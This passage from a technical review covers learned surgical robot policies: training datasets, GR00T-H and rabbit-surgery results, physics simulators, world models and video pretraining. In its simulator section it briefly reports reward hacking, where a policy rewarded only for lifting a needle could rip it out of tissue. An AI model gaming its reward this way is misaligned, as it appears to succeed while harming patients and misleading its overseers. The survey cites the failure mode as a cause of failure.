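| Setting | Datasets | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and other procedures on people | 11 | 499 |
| Phantoms and bench-top tasks | 57 | 119 |
| Computer simulation | 18 | 84 |
| Ex vivo tissue | 27 | 75 |
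| In vivo, in animals | 6 | 3 |

CMR Surgical supplied 489 of the 499 clinical hours, all recorded with its Versius robot. They cover prostate removal (169 hours), hysterectomy (122), hernia repair (119) and gallbladder removal (79). These recordings show bleeding, breathing and the variety of real patients. They are harder to learn from than laboratory demonstrations, which usually show one short task with a clear goal. Nelson and colleagues released step labels for about 205 of these hours, but a program generated most of the labels. On test recordings, the program correctly identified about 65% of the phases for gallbladder removal and 75% for hysterectomy.

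The three hours of in vivo data are the smallest part of the collection, so researchers have very few open demonstrations for testing a policy on living animals, which they would normally do before testing it on people. Most of the attempts in the collection are also successful, which limits what a policy can learn about recovering from errors.

### How GR00T-H learned from it

Nelson and colleagues used the collection to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model for surgery. They started with GR00T-N1.6, a general robot model from NVIDIA with about three billion parameters, and continued its training on 601 hours of real surgical tasks, leaving out simulation, ultrasound and flexible endoscopy. The Versius recordings made up more than four-fifths of those hours, so the team limited them to about a fifth of the training samples to keep the model from learning mostly from one robot and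 a few operations.

The robots in the collection have different arms and joints, and even two robots of the same model can behave differently because their cables stretch and wear. The team therefore expressed all movements as changes in the position and angle of the instrument tip. All the robots share most of the network, but each robot set-up has its own final layers, which turn the shared layers' output into movements for that machine.

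This training gave the model general surgical experience. Before each test, the team fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the task being tested, adjusting only the parts that produce movements.

### How well GR00T-H performed

The main test used the SutureBot stitch, which the team divided into five tasks. The team ran GR00T-H, GR00T-N1.6 and ACT once each on every arrangement of the robot, pad and needle before moving to the next arrangement. They tested a fourth model, LingBot-VA, in a separate session. It predicts future video frames as well as movements, and had been trained on 50 hours of Open-H-Embodiment before fine-tuning.

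| Model | Surgical data before fine-tuning | Reached and passed the needle through the wound | Completed the stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 601 hours | 12/20 | 5/20 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | None | 4/20 | 0/20 |
| ACT | None | 4/20 | 0/20 |
| LingBot-VA | 50 hours | 1/20 | 0/20 |

GR00T-H was clearly more capable here, but five completed stitches are too few to measure its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 49%.

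GR00T-H also performed better on an unfamiliar wound under different lighting, succeeding in 54% of individual tasks on average, compared with 30% for GR00T-N1.6 and 5% for ACT. Its advantage over GR00T-N1.6 came mostly from handling the needle. The gap was smaller for knot tying, where GR00T-H succeeded in 50% of attempts and GR00T-N1.6 in 45%.

The team then moved from silicone to pork belly with the skin on. They divided a suture into 29 steps and tested GR00T-H ten times on each. It succeeded in 64% of the trials. It picked up the needle and completed the three knot-tying steps every time, but opened the wound in only four of ten trials. It did worst on the two steps that involved cutting the thread, succeeding twice on one and three times on the other. Nelson and colleagues suggest that cutting is hard because the movement must be quick and precise. They did not report a complete 29-step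 suture on pork, or results for other models on this tissue.

None of these tests involved living tissue. GR00T-H also has no way to detect or respond to a tear, a broken instrument or a patient who moves.

### How small errors add up

A policy can perform most steps well and still almost never finish a procedure. If a procedure has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. For the 29-step suture to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need a success rate of

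p = 0.95^(1/29) ≈ 0.998

or about 99.8%. If every step succeeded 64% of the time, the robot would finish about one suture in 400,000. GR00T-H's uneven results make the estimate even worse. Nelson and colleagues give separate results for ten steps on which it did poorly or moderately well. The chance of completing just those ten in a row is about 1 in 4,500, even if the other 19 never fail.

The SutureBot results provide a rough check on this method. The product of ACT's success rates on the four tasks is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 26%, and ACT completed three stitches out of ten. But how the robot completes one step can affect the next, because a needle gripped at a bad angle is harder to push through tissue.

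Researchers can measure this by counting only the attempts in which the earlier steps succeeded. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) reports 600 trials of short surgical tasks on a real robot. The best policy completed a three-stage needle task 60% of the time. After reaching the needle and picking it up, the policy regrasped it in only 66.7% of attempts, so most failures came at that last stage.

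A policy that can recover from mistakes can be much less accurate on each attempt. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)², where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For 95% overall success across 29 steps, each attempt would need to succeed about 96% of the time instead of 99.8%. With two retries, 88% would be enough. This helps explain why SRT-H could complete 17 tasks in a row despite making mistakes.

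Retries work only for mistakes that the robot can notice and undo. If it places a clip in the wrong spot, it can reopen its jaws as long as the clip hasn't locked, but it can't reverse a cut through the wrong duct. For irreversible steps, the policy still has to be right the first time, and ten trials can't show that it will be, because even ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate of 74%.

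### Whether more data made the difference

Comparing GR00T-H with GR00T-N1.6 gives the best evidence that more surgical data helps, because the two models have the same design and general robot training. Nelson and colleagues also tested how much fine-tuning data each model needed. The table shows average success on three suturing tasks, with ten trials of each.

| Model | Fine-tuned on about 2 hours | Fine-tuned on about 6 hours |
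|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 47% | 73% |
| ACT | 47% | 50% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 20% | 37% |

GR00T-H performed nearly as well with a third of the fine-tuning data as ACT did with all of it. Tripling the data barely improved ACT but improved GR00T-H by 26 percentage points. A hospital with a new robot might therefore need fewer local demonstrations if it started from a model like GR00T-H.

However, the table doesn't show that GR00T-H's 601 hours of training data included SutureBot itself, as well as 17 hours of wound closure recorded at the same university. The version fine-tuned on two hours of SutureBot had therefore probably already trained on much of the other four. Its results show that surgical training helped, but not that a hospital could teach the model an unfamiliar task with two hours of data.

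A smaller experiment largely avoids this problem. The team fine-tuned both models on 22 minutes of demonstrations from MIRA, a surgical robot absent from GR00T-H's 601-hour training mixture. GR00T-H again did better than GR00T-N1.6. The task was only to pick up a needle, but the result is better evidence that training on other surgical robots can help with a new one.

The reason GR00T-H beat ACT is less clear. The models differ in size and design as well as in training data, and the robot had changed since Haworth and colleagues tested ACT. Its instruments had worn, and the team had replaced some wrist cameras with slightly different ones. ACT completed three of ten stitches in the original tests but none of 20 in the later ones. GR00T-H's 25% success rate is no better than ACT's original 30%. Nelson and colleagues conclude that diverse training made GR00T-H more resistant to these changes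 in the robot. That is plausible, but about a third of GR00T-H's training samples came from da Vinci robots at the same university, so training on similar equipment could also have helped.

The experiments also don't show how much the human operations contributed. Those operations supplied most of the hours but only about a fifth of the training samples, and the published comparisons don't include a version of GR00T-H trained without them. If laboratory demonstrations of suturing produced most of the improvement, thousands more hours of ordinary operations might add little. The earlier π0 experiment, in which 20,000 gallbladder demonstrations did not improve stitching, gives some reason to suspect this. A fair test would compare several versions trained on different amounts and kinds of data, using a task absent from their training data.

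Such tests are expensive because they need a real robot. Nelson and colleagues note that a model's error on recorded demonstrations poorly predicts whether it will succeed at controlling the robot. They therefore screened versions of GR00T-H using a world model, which generates video of what would happen next. They also used Open-H-Embodiment to train a broader world model, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, which covers nine kinds of robot.

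### From laboratory tissue to living animals

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a policy trained on demonstrations removed the appendix from three of four living rabbits. The South Korean team collected the demonstrations without a robot, by attaching small sensors to ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments, which surgeons use far more often than robots for abdominal operations.

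A few sensors are enough because a keyhole instrument passes through a fixed port in the abdominal wall. It can tilt in two directions, rotate and slide in or out, but it can't move sideways at the port. A motion sensor measures the instrument's angle, a distance sensor pointed at the port measures its depth, and a magnetic sensor measures how wide its jaws are open. In tests against a robot arm, the depth measurement was off by 1.36 mm on average. Methods that estimate an instrument's position from video, as *SurgVIL* does, are often off by several millimetres.

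The team also measured the effect of a timing error. In an early version of the device, the depth reading lagged the angle reading by about a third of a second. The team trained one policy on corrected data and another on uncorrected data, then ran each 16 times in a simulator. The policy trained on corrected data lifted the appendix safely in 81% of its runs, and the other did so in 19%. Yet the policy trained on uncorrected data predicted the recorded movements slightly more accurately, so the worse policy would have scored higher if the team had tested both only against the recordings.

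For the live operations, a surgeon recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits, lasting 135 minutes in total. Most were rehearsals in which the surgeon pressed the pedal for the electric cutting current with the current off. The surgeon made only one real cut on each animal, so the recordings included at most four real cuts. The team trained the policy from scratch on these recordings and tested it on four other rabbits.

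In each test, the surgeon positioned the instruments and handed control to two robot arms. In three rabbits, the policy grasped and lifted the appendix, then cut it with electric current, without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on one arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could move it, and the team finished the operation by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

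Yee and colleagues note that autonomous robots had operated on living animals before, citing the STAR robot, which joined sections of bowel using markers and movement plans that engineers had designed. They believe theirs is the first learned policy to use electric cutting current in a living animal. This matters because cutting with current is hard to reverse, and cutting was the step where GR00T-H failed most often on pork.

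The policy had more help than SRT-H. The surgeon pressed a key to move it from one phase to the next, because the program meant to judge this from the video matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time. SRT-H chose its own steps, but on organs outside the body. No policy described here has both chosen its own steps and completed them in a living animal. Three successes in four attempts leave the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%.

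Yee and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T-H on their laboratory demonstrations and ran it in the simulator. It never closed the jaws on the tissue, while the design they chose for the live operations completed the approach in 13 of 16 runs. Training on hundreds of hours of surgery therefore does not guarantee success on a new robot and task. The result does not show that the surgical training was useless, because the simulator's images differed from the real video GR00T-H had learned from, and only the other policy was given the correct phase of the operation.

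The team concludes that policies for living tissue need demonstrations on living tissue. Training first on dead rabbits reduced the policy's prediction error when the team used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference with half or more. This is limited evidence, because the team had already found that prediction error didn't reliably indicate how a policy would behave. The versions trained on a quarter of the recordings also passed the same checks as those trained on all of them. Since the team tried only the full version on animals, the experiment can't show whether about 30 minutes of live demonstrations would have been enough.

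## How far can simulation replace real recordings?

Yee and colleagues needed living rabbits to record their demonstrations. A simulator could spare researchers much of that work if policies trained in it still work on real tissue. Researchers also use simulators to test policies, and hope to use them to produce cases that real recordings rarely contain.

Physics simulators use equations written by programmers to calculate how instruments and tissue move. World models instead learn from recorded video to predict what the camera will see next.

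### How a policy practises in a physics simulator

Most of the policies described so far learned by copying a person. A policy can also learn in a physics simulator through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and favouring those that earn a higher score. One round of practice at picking up a needle works as follows.

1. The simulator stores the state of the scene, including the position and speed of the instruments, the needle and the tissue.
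2. The policy receives this state, or an image of it, and outputs an action, such as moving the gripper 2 mm down.
3. The physics engine calculates the resulting forces and collisions over a fraction of a second and updates the state.
4. The simulator draws the new scene as an endoscope would show it.
5. A reward function scores the result, for instance with 1 if the gripper has lifted the needle and 0 if it has not.

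Training repeats this loop and adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula doesn't include recorded actions, so the policy can learn without demonstrations, although researchers often add some to speed up training.

Someone has to write the reward function, and a poorly written one can teach the wrong behaviour. A policy rewarded only for lifting the needle could earn the full reward by ripping it out of the tissue. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward hacking and lists it among the main causes of failure.

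Trial and error is possible in a simulator because failures there do no harm. Nearly every attempt fails early in training, so this could not be done on patients, and on a phantom it would take too long. At ten seconds per attempt, a real robot working day and night would need almost four months to make a million attempts. A computer running 1,000 copies of the scene at normal speed would need less than three hours.

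The table describes three widely used surgical simulators, with details from Shahid and colleagues and from Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*.

| Simulator | Released | Tasks | Treatment of soft tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurRoL | 2021 | 10 | Built on an engine for rigid objects, with a soft-tissue method added in 2024 |
| LapGym | 2023 | 12 | Divides tissue into small connected blocks |
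| ORBIT-Surgical | 2024 | 14 | Also uses connected blocks, and runs on graphics processors |

### Why tissue is hard to simulate

Tissue is harder to simulate than a steel needle because it can change shape at every point. The needle keeps its shape, so a simulator only has to track where it is and what it touches. For tissue, LapGym and ORBIT-Surgical use the finite element method, which divides an organ into many small blocks and calculates how each one pushes and pulls on its neighbours. The result depends on how stiff the blocks are.

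Suppose an instrument pulls with a force F of 0.2 newtons on a strip of tissue 50 mm long, 10 mm wide and 2 mm thick. In the simplest model, the strip stretches by

ΔL = FL / (AE)

where L is its length, A is the area of its cross-section and E is its stiffness. With a stiffness of 50 kilopascals, the strip stretches by 10 mm. If the real tissue is twice as stiff, it stretches by only 5 mm. A policy that had practised on the softer version would then expect the edge of the tissue to be 5 mm from its real position, an error larger than the width of many cystic ducts.

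Real tissue doesn't follow this formula closely. It stiffens as it stretches, may be stiffer in one direction than another, and slowly relaxes when an instrument holds it under tension. To set realistic values, researchers would have to pull and press on samples in several directions and at several speeds while measuring force and change in shape. They would also need to measure how much force it takes to extend a cut, how easily steel slides over the surface, and how firmly neighbouring layers stick together. These values differ between patients and change with inflammation or loss of blood supply. Most surgical robots have no force sensor at the instrument tip, so ordinary operations don't provide these measurements.

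Cutting is also hard to simulate because it separates connected blocks, so the simulator has to rebuild its model of the organ during the cut. Bleeding depends on blood pressure, clotting and where the instruments press, and it also changes what the camera sees. Contact is hard because the force between a gripper and a needle can jump from zero to its full value within a fraction of a millimetre, so a tiny error in position can determine whether the needle stays put or slips.

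Developers have to trade realism against speed. Shahid and colleagues rate LapGym's tissue as the most realistic among simulators of its type, but LapGym can't run as many simulations at once as simulators built for graphics processors. The faster simulators can't accurately reproduce tissue that has a blood supply and stiffness that varies with direction. Zbinden and colleagues conclude that even advanced simulators with cutting, stitching and cautery lack realistic models of tissue made of several materials.

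A simulator can replace the physics of grasping with a rule. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026) builds on SurRoL, whose engine detects contact well for rigid objects but poorly for soft ones. Its simulator therefore attaches an object to the gripper whenever their positions and movements meet conditions taken from experiments on real objects. Grasping looks right when the conditions hold, but a policy can't learn from this simulator how tissue slips or tears.

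A robot can also correct for the simulation's errors during the operation. Liu, Wei and colleagues trained a model on simulated data to predict how tissue will deform, and used it to choose where a robot should grasp tissue that covers an organ. As the robot pulls, it tracks the visible edge of the tissue and adjusts its movements, so the prediction only has to be good enough to find a sensible starting point.

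### What carries over to a real robot

The drop in performance between a simulator and real hardware is called the sim-to-real gap. An experiment in *SurRoL* (2021) shows how a small simplification can cause one. Researchers trained two policies to pick up a needle, one in a version of the simulator that counted a grasp as successful when the gripper came within 2 mm of the needle, and the other with more realistic physics that required contact.

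The policies did almost equally well in their own simulators, succeeding in 82.0% and 83.5% of attempts. On a real da Vinci research robot, the policy trained with the 2 mm rule often failed because it closed the gripper beside the needle without touching it. The policy trained with contact physics did much better. The researchers could not have predicted this difference from the simulated scores. An easier task had already transferred well in 2021, when a policy trained in SurRoL picked up a piece of gauze and carried it to within 5 mm of its target in 24 of 25 attempts on the real robot.

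The usual way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomisation. The policy is trained in thousands of simulated worlds that differ in lighting, colour, camera position, friction, stiffness or delay. Training maximises the average reward over all these variations, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them. But varying these values can't add a process that the simulator has no equations for, such as bleeding.

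Shahid and colleagues cite some evidence for this method. In a study by Haiderbhai and colleagues, a policy trained with domain randomisation cut rope on a real robot in 90% to 97.5% of attempts. Scheikl and colleagues used a different method to reduce the visual difference between simulation and reality, and their policy for handling soft tissue succeeded about 50% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomisation, because rope is much easier to simulate than tissue.

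Few studies have directly measured the gap between simulation and reality. Shahid and colleagues searched the literature from January 2015 to March 2026 and found only seven that reported results from both settings. The change in success rate from simulation to reality ranged from a loss of 50 percentage points to a gain of 10. They estimate that 65% to 70% of research in the field is done only in simulation, though this is a rough judgement rather than a count. They found no case in which a robot trained by reinforcement learning had operated autonomously on a living person.

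Even studies that test a policy both in simulation and on a real robot may not measure the same thing in each. *SimRetract* (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation to take over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. Researchers tested them on 50 simulated arrangements and then on 50 real ones, which two surgeons set up on an artificial abdomen. In the simulator, they measured how far the retractor moved after the surgeon let go. On the real robot, they checked whether the tissue stayed open, which matters more to a surgeon. The simulator also gave the policy a perfect outline of the instrument, while the real robot had to find the instrument in a camera image. A fall in performance could therefore come from errors in the camera software as well as from differences between simulated and real physics.

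### From a simulator to a living pig

The strongest result for simulator training comes from *Surgical embodied intelligence for generalized task autonomy in laparoscopic robot-assisted surgery* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), by Yonghao Long, Qi Dou and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). They trained policies in the SurRoL simulator and ran them on a real surgical robot without retraining them on real demonstrations.

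The system in CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* has four parts. Vision software trained on large general image collections identifies the relevant objects and estimates their depth from the robot's two-lens endoscope. A second program converts this into physical quantities, such as the position of a piece of gauze relative to the gripper. The simulator-trained policy uses those quantities to plan the movement, and a conventional controller guides the instrument to its target with feedback from the camera. The paper attributes the policy's transfer from simulation to the real robot to this conversion of images into physical quantities.

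The design removes much of the visual gap between simulation and reality because the policy never has to interpret a real image. A gauze 30 mm to the left is the same input in the simulator and in the body, whatever the tissue looks like. The controller can also correct small errors during the final approach. However, the policy still learned how objects respond to touch from SurRoL's simplified physics.

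The team tested the system on pig stomach tissue outside the body and then in a living pig weighing about 30 kg. According to CUHK (2025), the robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in the live animal. It used only its own endoscope, with no extra sensors. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery* adds that the robot worked in a "supervised autonomy safety mode". The test involved no patients, although the headline calls it a clinical validation.

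Neither announcement reports how many attempts the robot made, how many succeeded or how often a person intervened, so we can't estimate its reliability from them. The result does show that a policy trained in simulation can carry out short assisting tasks in a living animal. These tasks depend mainly on reaching the right place and closing the instrument, so they require less realistic simulated tissue than dissecting a cystic duct out of inflamed fat would.

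### How a world model predicts video

World models avoid the need to measure tissue stiffness because they learn from recordings of how tissue moved. Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, which Nelson and colleagues trained on Open-H-Embodiment, starts from a single video frame and 12 proposed robot movements. It generates the 12 frames that should follow, or a little over a second of video. The last generated frame then becomes the starting point for the next 12. If W is the model, sₜ the frame at moment t and aₜ the proposed movement, each round calculates

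(sₜ₊₁, …, sₜ₊₁₂) = W(sₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊₁₁)

During training, the model generates video for movements that a real robot made, and the training program adjusts the model to match the real recording, so the training data must include kinematics as well as video. *SurgTransfer* (2026) explains that other surgical world models take a written description instead of kinematics, such as the phase of the operation or a step within a stitch. Those models can produce surgical scenes, but they can't show what a particular movement of a robot's arm would do.

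Nelson and colleagues trained Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator on 32 datasets from nine kinds of robot, with half of the training on human operations recorded with the Versius robot. To test it, they replayed movements from recordings it had not trained on and compared the generated video with the real video, frame by frame, for about seven seconds. Bench-top scenes stayed close to the original, and errors grew slowly. Scenes with real tissue were less accurate throughout and varied more between repeated runs. In these scenes, wet surfaces reflect the endoscope's light, instruments block the view, and anatomy changes shape. The tissue results come from only seven datasets, with two recordings from each.

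A generated video can look realistic but be physically wrong. One reason is that a single image doesn't show much of what determines what happens next, such as how tight a thread is, how firmly a gripper is holding, or where a needle is when an instrument hides it. Scenes that look identical can therefore turn out differently, but the model has to generate one plausible continuation. The model also isn't constrained by physical equations, so it can make a needle disappear or pass through a gripper.

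The usual measures of image quality can miss such errors. Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator's images have 512 by 288 pixels, or 147,456 in total. If a needle covers 150 of them and the model draws it in completely the wrong place, only about 300 pixels are wrong, or 0.2% of the image. The average error would barely change, even though the robot had missed its target. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether instruments are in the right position or whether contact with tissue is plausible. They tried measures based on the instruments' outlines, but these were not reliable across robots.

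### Training policies on generated video

World models could supply training data if the videos they generate came with action labels. He, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cosmos-H-Surgical* with a world model also known as SurgWorld. They further trained a general video model on 2,447 short surgical clips covering four actions: grasping a needle, pushing it through tissue, pulling the thread and tying a knot. Experts had described each clip in detail, including which instrument touched which structure. Without this training, the general model drew the wrong instrument in a scene that began with none in view.

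SurgWorld generates a video from one frame and a written instruction, but no data on the instruments' movements. To add that data, He and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model, which infers the actions that could have caused the changes between images. It compares two frames 16 steps apart and estimates the position, angle and jaw opening of both instruments at every step between them. The team then trained GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, on real demonstrations and on the generated videos with their estimated movements.

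The test task was to pick up a needle from a rubber pad and pass it from one instrument to the other. Adding the generated data brought the policy's predicted movements closer to those people had recorded. That is weaker evidence than a higher success rate on the robot, as Yee and colleagues' experiment with mistimed recordings showed. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a world model to control the robot directly, makes the same criticism of earlier work.

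Generated data can also contain errors that real demonstrations can't. If a generated video shows a needle jumping into a gripper 2 mm away, the inverse dynamics model may estimate the gripper's path correctly, but the policy then learns from the label that closing the jaws 2 mm from the needle works. Policies learned the same mistake from SurRoL's 2 mm rule in 2021.

The method also still needs robot recordings. He and colleagues collected 60 demonstrations of the needle task for training and testing, and used another 66 recordings of general movement from the same robot to train the inverse dynamics model. A laboratory with a different robot would have to make its own recordings. So far, the evidence for training in the SurRoL simulator is stronger than the evidence for training on generated video, because SurRoL training has led to completed tasks in an animal.

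### Testing policies in simulation

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, only one attempt can run at a time, and tests on tissue may need ethical approval. Zbinden and colleagues built Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, a world model, to do some of this testing in generated video. The policy receives an image and proposes movements, the world model generates the next 12 frames, and the policy responds to the last of them. A full-length attempt at a suturing task takes more than 60 of these rounds, so nearly all the images the policy responds to are generated.

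A separate program then judges the video. Zbinden and colleagues trained it on 2,310 labelled clips to recognise success and physically impossible events, such as a gripper passing through an object. If one of these events happens before the task is complete, the attempt counts as a failure. The program agreed with human raters about as well as two human raters agreed with each other.

To check the simulator against reality, the team took three vision-language-action models and trained two versions of each, one for half as long as the other. They ran the six resulting policies on four suturing tasks, ten times each, on a real da Vinci research robot. They then repeated every attempt in the simulator, starting from the same first image. Across the 24 combinations of policy and task, human ratings of the simulated videos correlated with real success rates at 0.72, and the automatic ratings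 at 0.76. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated scores rose exactly in line with the real ones.

A correlation of 0.72 means the simulated scores account for about half of the variation in real performance. The correlations for individual tasks are less certain because each rests on only six policies. For human ratings, these correlations ranged from 0.47 for passing the needle between instruments to 0.84 for tying knots, and only the one for knot tying is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Telling half-trained policies apart from fully trained ones may also be easier than choosing between two good candidates.

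The simulator overestimated success, showing needles snapping into misaligned grippers more often than falling out of good grasps. Zbinden and colleagues traced much of this bias to the training data by comparing two versions of the model.

| Training recordings | Average overestimate of success | Average correlation with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Including failed attempts | 14 percentage points | 0.71 |
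| Without failed attempts | 32.5 percentage points | 0.62 |

When trained without examples of failure, the model tended to show bad attempts as successful. Its ranking of the policies changed much less, so a developer could use even the more biased version to discard weak policies, but could not rely on its success rates.

The team also tried a version of SRT-H, the gallbladder policy, on nine attempts at clipping and cutting with pig tissue. The policy succeeded in seven on the real robot and eight in the simulator. These close scores are weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because one that showed success every time would have scored nine, only one further from the real result than Cosmos-Surg-dVRK's eight. The pig recordings used to train the simulator also contained only successes and recoveries, with no failures, so the bias found in the suturing tests may apply here too.

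This evidence supports using world models to choose which policies to test on a real robot, as Nelson and colleagues did while developing GR00T-H. It applies to tasks and robots that appear in the model's training recordings. Nelson and colleagues have not yet shown that the automated testing works with their nine-robot model. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) speeds up that model to respond in real time, so a surgeon at a console or a policy can operate inside it. So far its developers have demonstrated it on bench-top suturing.

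Developers can also test robots in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular place or body built from measurements. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes a twin of an operating room in which researchers tried different versions of software for a humanoid robot that clears away bottles and other objects after a procedure. They varied the task in software, then ran a selected version on a real robot in a mock operating room. This approach suits a room full of solid objects better than an abdomen. Mathias Unberath, who presented the work, said that tests of a robot that makes its own decisions must cover the range of anatomy and situations it may meet.

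### Producing rare cases

Simulation has the least evidence behind it for the injuries and unusual anatomy that recordings lack. It is most worth trying when the rare feature is a shape, because a programmer can move the cystic artery in front of the duct or add a second branch, and a digital twin built from a CT scan can copy a real patient's anatomy. But the scan doesn't show how firmly scar tissue holds the organs together or how much force would tear them, so the simulated operation may still go differently from the real one.

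Current simulated tests mostly vary simpler things, such as an object's starting position. *SuFIA-BC* (2025) tested policies on virtual organs, with 20 attempts at each task. In one task, the needle started at a random point within 2.5 cm of a central point along one axis and 1 cm along the other. This tests whether a policy can find a needle in a new place, but not whether it can handle swollen tissue, blood or a damaged duct.

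Complications that unfold over time are harder to simulate. A simulated bleed needs equations for pressure and clotting, and a policy trained to stop it will also learn any errors in those equations. A world model learns from recordings instead, and most of those show operations that went well. Leaving failed needle grasps out of the training data more than doubled Cosmos-Surg-dVRK's error. A model trained without recordings of torn arteries can still generate a video of a surgeon clamping one, but it has no sound basis for predicting what happens next.

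Zbinden and colleagues gave their pig gallbladder model movement commands unlike any in its training data, and it produced coherent images. They had no real recordings of the same movements for comparison, so the test shows that the model can respond to unfamiliar commands but not that its responses are correct.

Simulated cases can't supply the missing proof of safety either. A computer could simulate overnight the roughly 1,300 injury-free operations needed to show an injury rate below 0.23%, but they would show only that the rate is that low in the simulator. The real rate could differ by as much as the simulator's error, which averaged 14 percentage points for Cosmos-Surg-dVRK on simple needle tasks, about 60 times the 0.23% rate. Running more simulated operations would not reduce that error, and measuring it would require recordings of real complications, which researchers don't have.

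## What can be learned from video alone?

Better simulators and world models need more recordings, but most recordings of operations are plain video, without the commands that moved the instruments. Researchers use such video to train models to interpret surgery, to estimate how the instruments moved, and to teach a model how surgical scenes change before it learns to control a robot.

### Learning to interpret surgery with few labels

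Systems that interpret operations can make the most direct use of plain video, because they don't need action labels. Borgioli and colleagues used self-supervision to pretrain OmniRAS, a family of models for robotic surgery.

1. The training program takes a clip of about four seconds and divides its 16 frames into small patches.
2. The program hides some of the patches. A network called an encoder turns the visible ones into lists of numbers that summarise them.
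3. A second network uses these summaries to predict the summaries of the hidden patches.
4. Another encoder, which has access to the hidden patches, produces the correct summaries. The program adjusts the first two networks to bring their predictions closer to these.

Because the model predicts summaries instead of pixels, it doesn't have to predict details such as smoke or the exact shape of a reflection. It can learn how instruments and anatomy are arranged and how that arrangement changes.

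Developers then add a small classifier and train it on labelled video. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) recommends this approach for teams with few labels.

Earlier training on other data can help even when researchers have only a handful of labelled operations. In *Closing the data gap*, Hashemi, Mose and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on labelled recordings of robotic surgery on pigs, so this stage was not self-supervised. They then adapted the network to recordings of 15 procedures on patients. It was more accurate than a network trained only on the patient recordings, scoring 90.5% rather than 82.7% for recognising actions and 60.4% rather than 40.8% for judging skill. Even before it had seen any patient data, the pig-trained network recognised actions slightly better than the patient-trained one.

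### What OmniRAS gained from surgical video

OmniRAS started from V-JEPA 2.1, a model Meta trained on general video. Borgioli and colleagues trained it further on about 2,650 hours of surgical video from 19 datasets. About 51% of those hours showed da Vinci robotic surgery, a third came from one mixed collection of YouTube videos, and 15% showed ordinary keyhole surgery.

The table shows the three main training runs. The triplet score measures how well the model recognised the instrument, action and target together in robotic gallbladder removals. The phase score comes from robotic prostate removals. Both are out of 100.

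| Clips seen in training | Training video | Triplet score | Phase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | Surgical | 33.3 | 73.5 |
| 18.4 million | Same as above | 32.4 | 75.0 |
| 36.9 million | Surgical, plus general video and Open-H-Embodiment | 35.7 | 84.0 |

Doubling the computation on the same video made little difference. The longest run did best, but its training video had also changed, so Borgioli and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to computation alone. The runs don't show whether more hours of surgical video would help. At four seconds each, 36.9 million clips add up to about 41,000 hours, so the model saw much of the same video many times.

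The team also tried different mixes of video in smaller runs and found no consistent effect. One large model trained with Open-H-Embodiment scored almost seven points lower on triplets than one trained without it, but the team had also launched the two runs differently, and a matched test on smaller models showed no difference. The best mix of robotic, keyhole and general video therefore remains unknown.

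Comparing OmniRAS with the general model it started from gives a better idea of what surgical video contributed. When the team trained only a classifier on top of each model, surgical pretraining raised the score for gallbladder phases from 23.8 to 44.9. When the team also retrained the last four blocks of each model, the gap shrank to 3.5 points (44.4 against 47.9). On prostate phases, the two models tied at 82.4 with only a classifier trained.

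For triplets, retraining those blocks added five to seven points, while surgical pretraining added one to three more. Labelled examples of the task therefore mattered more than unlabelled surgical video. Surgical pretraining also reduced accuracy at recognising everyday actions from 60.3% to 53.8%.

General models given a few examples did much worse than fully retrained models. Claude Opus 5 scored 13.9 on triplets, while a combination of fully retrained OmniRAS models scored 42.6. Newer general models may have narrowed that gap.

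### Estimating movements from the picture

A policy needs the movements themselves. One way to estimate them is to match a computer model of the instrument to its image in each frame. *SurgiPose* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach.

1. A program outlines the instrument in the first frame.
2. The program draws the computer model at 324 combinations of position and rotation, adjusts each to fit the image better, and keeps the best match.
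3. For each later frame, it starts from the previous match and adjusts the model's position, angle and jaw opening until the drawing fits again.
4. The change in position and angle from one frame to the next becomes the action label.

Depth is the hardest to estimate with one camera. An instrument 100 mm from the lens looks only about 6% smaller if it moves 6 mm further away. The method tended to place instruments too far from the camera. Its estimated paths were off by an average of 9.7 mm for lifting tissue and 12.0 mm for picking up a needle.

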